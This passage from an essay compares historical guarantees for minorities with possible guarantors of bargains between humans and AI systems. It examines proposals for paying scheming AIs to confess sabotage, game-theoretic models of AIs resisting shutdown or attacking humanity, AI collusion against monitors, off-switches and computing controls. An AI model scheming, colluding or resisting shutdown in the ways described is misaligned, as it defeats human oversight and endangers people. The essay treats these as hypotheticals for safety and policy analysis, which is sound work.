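There are good replies to this argument. Kosovo's Albanians relied on peaceful resistance for most of the 1990s, and the rebels gained support after the Bosnian peace talks of 1995 left Kosovo off the agenda. On this account, neglect radicalised them more than any promise did. Alex Bellamy and Paul Williams (2012) argue that interventions are too rare for rebels to count on, and that uprisings did not become more common after UN members accepted a "responsibility to protect" people from mass atrocities in 2005. Extreme demands and foreign sympathy may also have a common cause, since severe repression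 produces both.

The evidence best supports the narrower claim that a partisan patron's support is dangerous when it is unconditional. Germany told Henlein's party what to demand and wanted those demands to fail. By contrast, the League refused petitions that asked for separation, and Sweden gave up its claim to Åland, so neither gave a minority much reason to risk a war.

### The historical cases compared

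The table applies these ideas to the guarantees since 1839, scoring each guarantor from 0 (low) to 2 (high) on its own stake in the promise, its power to punish a breach, its local presence, its independence from the parties, and its freedom to act without anyone else's consent. The scores are rough judgements, and other readers could reasonably change many of them by a point.

| Case and guarantor | Interest | Capacity | Presence | Independence | Acts alone | Outcome |
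|---|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|---|
| Belgium 1870: Britain | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | No invasion |
| Belgium 1914: Britain | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | Invaded, later restored |
| Luxembourg 1914: Britain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Invaded, no help |
| Jews of Romania 1878–1914: great powers | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Citizenship withheld |
| Poland's minorities 1920–34: League | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | Some settlements, then refusal |
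| Upper Silesia 1922–37: Mixed Commission | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | Partly held until it expired |
| Åland from 1921: League | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | Held |
| Greeks of Istanbul 1934–64: Greece | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | Most left |
| Czechoslovakia 1938–39: Britain and France | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Occupied, no help |
| Poland 1939: Britain | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | Invaded, Britain declared war |
| South Tyrol 1946–92: Austria | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Held after long delay |
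| Turkish Cypriots 1974: Turkey | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | Protected, Greek Cypriots displaced |
| Srebrenica 1995: United Nations | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | Captured, massacre |
| Ukraine 2014: United States and Britain | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | Crimea annexed |
| Nagorno-Karabakh 2023: Russia | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Armenians fled |

Of the guarantors discussed here, only Britain, in 1914 and 1939, and Turkey, in 1974, went to war over a breach. In all three cases the guarantor had a strong interest in the outcome and was free to act alone. A guarantor's presence on the ground achieved little without that interest. In Karabakh, for example, Russian peacekeepers did not protect the Armenians from Azerbaijan's 2023 offensive.

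The guarantees for Åland, South Tyrol and, for a time, Upper Silesia held without meeting Walter's conditions, since their guarantors had almost no power to punish violations. But these minorities did not have to disarm, and the governments had their own reasons to comply, such as reciprocity in Upper Silesia and the fact that kin states no longer claimed Åland or South Tyrol.

Belgium's two rows are nearly the same, although the outcomes were opposite, because the scores leave out Britain's advance warning in 1870 and Germany's war plan in 1914. Poland's guarantor kept its word in 1939 but could not help. Turkey scores well in every column except presence and independence, but no column measures whether a guarantor will stop once it has dealt with the breach.

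## Who could be a guarantor between humanity and AI

Humans and AI systems could each need a guarantor against the other. Companies own today's AI systems and can delete or retrain them at will, so an AI that made a deal with its developer would be the weaker party. If AI systems become much more capable than people, humanity will be the weaker party and will need some reason to believe that AI systems will leave it alone. In either case, a guarantor would have to meet Walter's conditions, mainly that it has an interest in upholding the promise and can punish a breach. It would also have to be independent enough for both sides to accept and able to detect cheating by either.

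Writers on the subject have mostly started from contract law or Fearon's work on war, not from the minority treaties. Comparisons between their proposals and the League, Cyprus or Srebrenica are therefore new inferences, supported only by the history.

### Trustees and named people for a weaker AI

Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris describe one kind of bargain in Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025). A schemer is an AI that pretends to share its developer's goals while working toward its own. They concentrate on early schemers, which have at most about a 1 percent chance of gaining significant control over the future. Such an AI can sabotage safety research, but its developer will soon replace it with a more capable model that may not share its goals, so it might do better by trading its cooperation for something it wants.

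The developer would donate money to a foundation, earmarked for that AI's interests. In return, the AI would demonstrate how it can deceive its overseers, stop its sabotage, report security holes and reveal any secret signals that AIs could use to collude. Most of the money would stay in escrow until people had better tools for checking whether the AI had kept the agreement. The AI and the trustees could then spend it on a cause the AI favoured, or on computing power to run copies of it, as long as this did no harm.

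The foundation is necessary because an AI is not a legal person and cannot sue. Petitioners to the League were similarly limited, since they were never parties to their own cases. Trustees could make contracts on the AI's behalf, but the AI would then have to trust them more than it trusts the company. The three authors admit that the law may not firmly bind trustees to such an unusual mission, so they would also choose trustees who care about it.

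*Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (Nardo, 2025) relies more on individuals. The AI promises to be safe and useful for a fixed term, such as 2026 to 2028. The company signs an ordinary contract to pay named people, who promise to use the money for the AI's benefit. A court can enforce the company's contract with these people but not their promise to the AI.

Nardo places these ideas on a scale from an AI that has legal rights and sues for itself to one that depends on named people, with the foundation in between. The choice depends on whether the AI expects more from judges or from particular humans, and Nardo would ask AIs which scheme they find most convincing. Nardo has come to think that most of the credibility would come from people known for keeping promises, whatever the legal arrangement.

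The guarantor has little to lose under either scheme. A trustee who cheated an AI would risk their reputation and perhaps a lawsuit. The developer may have a stronger reason to keep its word, because later models could learn from their training data how it had treated earlier ones. Researchers at Redwood Research therefore recommend making some deals with immediate payment, to build a record of kept promises. For the same reason, Nardo would be happy to give $100 to a charity at an AI's request.

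### Whether human courts and trustees would be impartial

In the discussion of Nardo's proposal, Raphael Roche objected that an AI would have good reason to distrust a legal system that humans created and staff, and compared the AI's position to that of a Palestinian before an Israeli court or an Israeli before a Palestinian one. Making the AI a legal person would not help, because the same judges would hear the case. Felix Calonder could be impartial between Germans and Poles in Upper Silesia because he was Swiss, but every human judge belongs to one side of a dispute between humans and an AI.

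*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) offers a partial answer, which is to let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for themselves. Trustees would then be unnecessary. Salib and Goldstein point out that American courts enforce the contracts of foreign companies and of immigrants who cannot vote. Governments seldom tax these groups into ruin, because that would destroy the benefits of dealing with them.

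In the same article, Salib and Goldstein say they expect people to unite against AIs if AIs did something frightening, and they doubt that AI rights would prevent this. They mention this to show that granting rights early is not very risky for humans, but an AI deciding whether to rely on those rights could take it as a warning.

An AI would also struggle to detect a breach. Mikhail Samin, another participant in the discussion, noted that a developer could invent the whole contract and show the AI a faked environment. Developers already train AIs on made-up facts. An AI normally forgets a negotiation, while the humans remember what it revealed. Nardo replied that an AI working freely on the internet would be harder to fool, since a company can forge an email from a trustee more easily than a live video call. But David Manheim pointed out that people would find such an AI harder to monitor.

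Which side acts first also matters. An AI that confesses to scheming has given up its most valuable information, much as the great powers gave up their best means of pressure when they recognised Romania in 1880. Escrow helps because the company has already handed over the money. One reader suggested that an escrow agent should hold the money and the named people should only judge whether the AI had earned it, so that they wouldn't be tempted to keep it.

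Stephen Fowler had nearly the opposite worry. Fowler thought that AI researchers and public figures should not feel obliged to a non-human entity that might be very good at manipulating them, and feared that individual researchers would start negotiating on their own. Another participant, who posts as Raemon, wanted to withhold payment until people could reliably detect and stop dangerous AIs. That precaution seems sensible, but it could delay payment for years, perhaps until after the AI's developer had shut it down.

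Trustees look workable for promises that require little sacrifice, such as a gift to a harmless cause, but much less convincing for promises that people would badly want to break. A more powerful AI might enforce such a promise on a weaker one's behalf, but people would suspect its motives, as Greek Cypriots suspected Turkey's.

### Hanson's case for a shared law

In 2009 the economist Robin Hanson argued on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that people worried too much about whether future robots would have the right values. Someone choosing a country to retire to looks for familiar company, low prices and safety from theft, and cares little how the inhabitants answer surveys about their values. Hanson compared humans living among vastly more capable robots to such retirees, with little labour to sell but with property to live on. He argued that they should be safe if the robots use the same law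 among themselves as they use with humans.

His readers asked why the robots would not simply exterminate everyone. He replied the next day in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, on Overcoming Bias. Short people could in principle kill all the tall people tonight, but they know that blond people might be next, and nobody knows where the killing would end. The first attack is hard to organise, but once a majority has carried it out, the next is easier. Members of a well-integrated group would also hear of the plan early, retaliate against its proposers and suggest other victims.

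On this argument, AIs would protect humans out of concern for their own safety, which is the self-interest Walter looks for. Hanson added the conditions that robots must become powerful gradually, obeying the law at each step, and must remain integrated with human society. In 1994 he had advised against treating uploads (copies of human minds running on computers) as property or banishing them to separate places.

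Hanson observed that violence is more common between groups that live apart. The Jews of Germany are a difficult case for him. By 1933 most of them were closely integrated with their neighbours, but too few of those neighbours defended them, and other groups' fear of being next did not stop the government. Integration means a majority loses more by attacking, but a determined majority may attack anyway.

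### Trade as a substitute for a guarantor

Salib and Goldstein model all humans as one player and all AIs as another, and do not rely on AIs to police one another. They start from present law, under which an AI is property. A company has reason to replace an AI that shares 40 percent of its goals with one that shares 80 percent. The first AI has reason to resist, and the authorities would side with the company. The invented payoffs below list the AIs' result first and the humans' second.

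| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|:---:|:---:|
| AIs attack | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

Humans and AIs each do better by attacking, whatever the other side does. Both therefore end up with a payoff of 1,000, although each could have had 3,000 if neither attacked. Threatening the AIs with legal penalties doesn't change this, because they already expect people to shut them down.

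A right not to be deleted is a fragile remedy. If it moves 1,500 from humans to AIs when humans exploit AIs that obey, the AIs end up with 1,500 and the humans with 3,500. The AIs then prefer obedience to war, and humans prefer exploiting them to leaving them alone. But if a one-sided attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no transfer works. The AIs need more than 1,000 to obey, so humans would keep less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving the AIs alone. The whole transfer also comes from humans, so the AIs would expect them to withdraw the right.

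Humans and AIs can both benefit from contracts. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time, and a court could make either party compensate the other for a breach. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that no court could enforce a contract not to destroy humanity, because no court would survive the breach. The courts would enforce only the small bargains, and the two sides would keep the peace because those bargains were worth more to them than a war. If each exchange is worth 3 to each side, and a successful attack is worth 5,000, then 1,667 exchanges are worth more than the attack.

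That result depends on how patient the parties are. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and write that including it would generally just require more exchanges. But if each exchange is worth only a fraction δ of the one before, even endless trade is worth no more than 3/(1 − δ). This exceeds 5,000 only when δ is above 0.9994. At 0.999, endless trade is worth 3,000, so no number of exchanges is enough.

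The authors say that their exact figures do not matter, but the model's structure is another problem. It assumes that trade keeps creating wealth forever while the attacker's gain stays fixed at 5,000. A victorious AI could keep producing with the captured factories and chips, so it would gain more from peace only if trade with humans were worth more than everything it could produce with their resources.

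They argue that humans could remain useful even to an AI that did every job better. An AI short of computing power might pay people to maintain its servers, because steering robots would use computing power it valued more. But if energy were scarce instead, people would be consuming it themselves, and the AI would do better to "let humans starve in the dark".

Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade reduces violence. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less religious conflict, and in a randomised trial, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But one of their footnotes describes how Portuguese inquisitors singled out the richest Jewish merchants to take their wealth. Turkey gave up a large share of its merchants in the 1923 population exchange. Even when a minority is economically useful, others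 may still rob it, or a government may want it to leave more than it wants its trade.

Even with contracts, each side would attack if it expected the other to. The paper therefore recommends granting AIs rights early, while they are still weak, as a sacrifice that shows humans mean to cooperate. It also recommends attaching duties to those rights, such as bans on buying weapons and on self-improvement without human oversight. A court can enforce such duties only while the government behind it is stronger than the AI.

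### Whether AIs would leave humans out

In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the idea that a shared law would keep humans safe from AI. They think a single AI might dominate, or several might merge or build a joint successor. They also argue that even if many AIs needed property rights among themselves, the AIs would have no reason to include humans. An AI could take from humans without other AIs concluding that it would steal from them, just as people who see a farmer take eggs from a hen don't conclude that the farmer steals from people.

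Yudkowsky and Soares add that AIs may be able to trust one another in ways that humans cannot match. One AI might inspect another's mind to check that it is honest, or two might supervise the building of a third that both trust. Humans could not tell an honest design from a fraudulent one. They compare human ownership of most of the world to a city whose laws give the property and the big decisions to mice. Nobody can predict when the people of that city will take over, but the arrangement will not last.

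The best reply comes from Hanson's argument about fear. In the egg example, everyone already agrees that hens are outside the law. But AIs might differ greatly in power, and a weak AI that watched strong ones rob humans could not be sure they wouldn't rob weak AIs next. It would therefore have reason to defend human property in order to protect its own.

If AIs can read one another's intentions, the weak AI could check that the strong ones meant to rob only humans. But the strong ones would need a reason to promise to spare an AI they could also overpower, and to keep that promise, so inspection helps most among AIs of similar strength. Hanson's argument seems plausible for a gradual transition with many unequal AIs. It gives humans much less reason to expect safety once the powerful AIs can verify one another's intentions and no longer need anybody else.

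Hanson's argument also requires AIs to treat the first breach as a threat to themselves, but they might help one another instead. Redwood Research notes that an early scheming AI could collude with its successor when one is supposed to monitor the other. Today's AI agents own nothing, so they have little reason to defend a law that protects property.

People might give some AIs such a reason. Redwood Research describes a contest for the loyalty of an early AI, which can side either with humans or with a stronger AI that does not exist yet. Humans have an advantage because they can negotiate now. An AI with money in escrow would also have a stake in a future that humans controlled, and might report other AIs to protect that stake, but it would still need somebody stronger to act on its reports.

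### States and international bodies

Governments are the most obvious candidates to act on such reports. They have police and armies, and power over the chip factories, data centres and electricity supplies that AI depends on. They also have a direct interest, since their own survival is at stake.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could reassure its rivals if powerful AI gave it an overwhelming advantage. Applying the paper's ideas to an AI as the dominant party goes beyond its scope, but much of the reasoning carries over. One of its suggestions is that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it has little control over and use them remotely. If the United States broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy the chips. Similarly, governments could let powerful AIs run only in data centres where people could cut the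 power.

They identify two difficulties that would be worse with an AI. A deposit that looks enormous today may be trivial to a party that later becomes far richer. A party's intentions may also change once overwhelming power is within reach. An AI's goals could change in further training, or it could help build a successor that did not share its commitments. A dominant party might also take back its deposit by force, though it would have to overcome its victim and the custodian at the same time.

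Salib and Goldstein argue that an off switch need not be perfect to deter an attack. They don't calculate how reliable it must be, but their payoffs allow a rough estimate. Suppose an AI gets 3,000 from peace, 5,000 from a successful attack, and nothing if the switch works. The switch deters an attack if it works more than 40 percent of the time. If the payoff from a successful attack grows to 50,000 while peace is still worth 3,000, the switch has to work more than 94 percent of the time. Guarantors would therefore need better controls as AI became more capable and harder to control.

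To keep such a switch, governments would have to know where all the large collections of chips were. Patell and Guest note that ruling out secret data centres might require tracking large amounts of computing power, with quite intrusive inspections. Governments would also need communications, weapons and trained staff that did not depend on the AIs they were trying to restrain. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that could cripple the production of advanced AI chips in an emergency, as a further deterrent. Using it would hurt an AI far more than it would hurt people, who do most of their ordinary computing on other hardware.

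Governments would also have to be willing to act. Bosnian Serb forces held Dutch soldiers hostage at Srebrenica, and a country whose hospitals and power grid ran on AI could be held hostage in a similar way. An AI could also offer one government an advantage over its rivals in return for standing aside. In 1914 Luxembourg's guarantors were on opposite sides of a war, so they could not act together.

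An international inspectorate could help detect breaches, as Calonder did in Upper Silesia, but it would need someone else to enforce its findings. If every government had to agree before anyone cut the power, one reluctant government could protect the AI. A several guarantee, under which each government could shut down the data centres on its own territory, would avoid this. But it would also let a frightened or hostile government break a peace that the AI had kept, and an AI that feared this would have more reason to attack first.

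### Proof-carrying contracts

Machines might do part of the guarantor's work. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a way to prevent breaches instead of punishing them. An AI agent runs inside a sealed system called the Airlock and can affect the world only through an agreed set of tools. For every action, it must supply a mathematical proof that the action keeps the contract's terms. A small program checks the proof, which is much easier than finding one, and blocks the action if the proof fails.

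Let C(s) mean that situation s complies with the contract, and let D(i, s, s′) mean that action i could turn s into s′. The agent must prove that, from every compliant s consistent with what it can see, every s′ that D allows for action i also complies. It must also prove that D covers i, because an action missing from D would otherwise pass automatically.

Their main example is a family that hires a travel agency's AI agent. The agent may spend at most €2,000, send the family's passport only to the consulate, and book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. When it tries to book an unrated hotel that pays the agency a commission, it cannot prove that the booking complies, so the booking fails. The Airlock holds the agency's €300 fee until the agent proves that the rooms are booked and the visa has been granted. The family cannot withhold the fee.

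If humans owed an AI something, the AI could use the same device, although the authors do not propose this. A company could not withhold payment once the AI had proved that it had done the work. But Redwood Research's authors would be paying mainly for honesty and an end to sabotage, which are much harder to prove than a hotel booking.

Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi prove that their guarantee holds even against a malicious agent if several assumptions are true. The model of each tool must cover everything the tool can do, and banks and hotels must honour their commitments. The agent must have no other way of reaching whatever the contract protects, and both parties must be able to verify the software that the Airlock is running. The terms must also express what the parties want. In the paper's example of terms that don't, a contract requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates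 to match.

These assumptions are reasonable for a holiday but very demanding for the safety of humanity. Nobody knows how to write "do not harm people" as a formula that covers every case. The paper leaves such judgements to an agreed expert, which may itself be an AI model, and acknowledges that a party could present its evidence in a way that wins a favourable verdict. The Airlock also protects only what people have placed under its control, so an AI running elsewhere can ignore it.

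The real guarantor is the person or government that keeps the AI inside and defends the building. Within its limits, the method makes a breach almost impossible, but it gives nobody a reason to maintain it. Ciliberto and his colleagues also warn that credible commitments can support harmful cooperation. AIs could use contracts like these to bind one another without reading each other's minds, and leave humans out.

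### Distant civilisations and simulators

A much more speculative candidate is the "cosmic host" discussed in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024), a very powerful being or group of beings that may exist and set norms for the universe. The host could consist of distant advanced civilisations, or of whoever runs a computer simulation in which humans live. Bostrom argues that people may have moral and practical reasons to build a superintelligence that respects such norms. He does not present the host as humanity's guarantor, so giving it that role goes beyond his argument.

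Such a guarantor would have to work through an AI's beliefs. An AI might treat humans well if it thought someone stronger could be watching how it treated the weak. In the illustration at the start, a penalty of 20 deterred a seizure only if the probability of the penalty was at least 0.4. With a penalty of 20,000, a probability of 0.0004 is enough.

Such tiny probabilities can support any conclusion. A host might prefer AIs to humans, or might reward an AI for seizing resources, and nobody has evidence about which is likelier. Humans could not complain to the host or learn whether it had accepted the role of guarantor. Researchers at Redwood Research mention a related idea, that AIs might cooperate with distant others they can never contact, and describe its assumptions as controversial. Uncertainty about these matters might make an AI somewhat more cautious, but people could not rely on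 that.

### The candidates compared

The ratings below are rough judgements about the next few years, except those in the row for other AIs, which apply to systems much more capable than today's.

| Guarantor | Whose promise | Interest | Capacity | Independence | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human courts and trustees | Humans' | Low | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Other AIs under a shared law | AIs' | Uncertain | High | Low | High |
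| States and international bodies | AIs' | High | Medium, likely to fall | Low | Medium |
| Operator of proof-carrying contracts | Either | Low | High, but only inside the system | Medium | High, but only inside the system |
| Distant civilisations or simulators | Either | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

These candidates differ from the historical guarantors most in their independence. Britain was separate from both Belgium and Germany, but judges, trustees and governments are all human, and an AI guarantor would be an AI. A state that restrains AI on humanity's behalf is the weaker party defending itself. Its position is closer to that of Ukraine, which has a large army of its own, than to that of the minorities of 1919, who had little protection except the guarantee.

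Some candidates could make up for one another's weaknesses. Governments could control the data centres and use machine-checked contracts to limit what AIs did there, while AIs with money in escrow reported attempts to cheat. People would have to set this up while they could still switch the AIs off, and it would become less reliable as AIs took over running the data centres.
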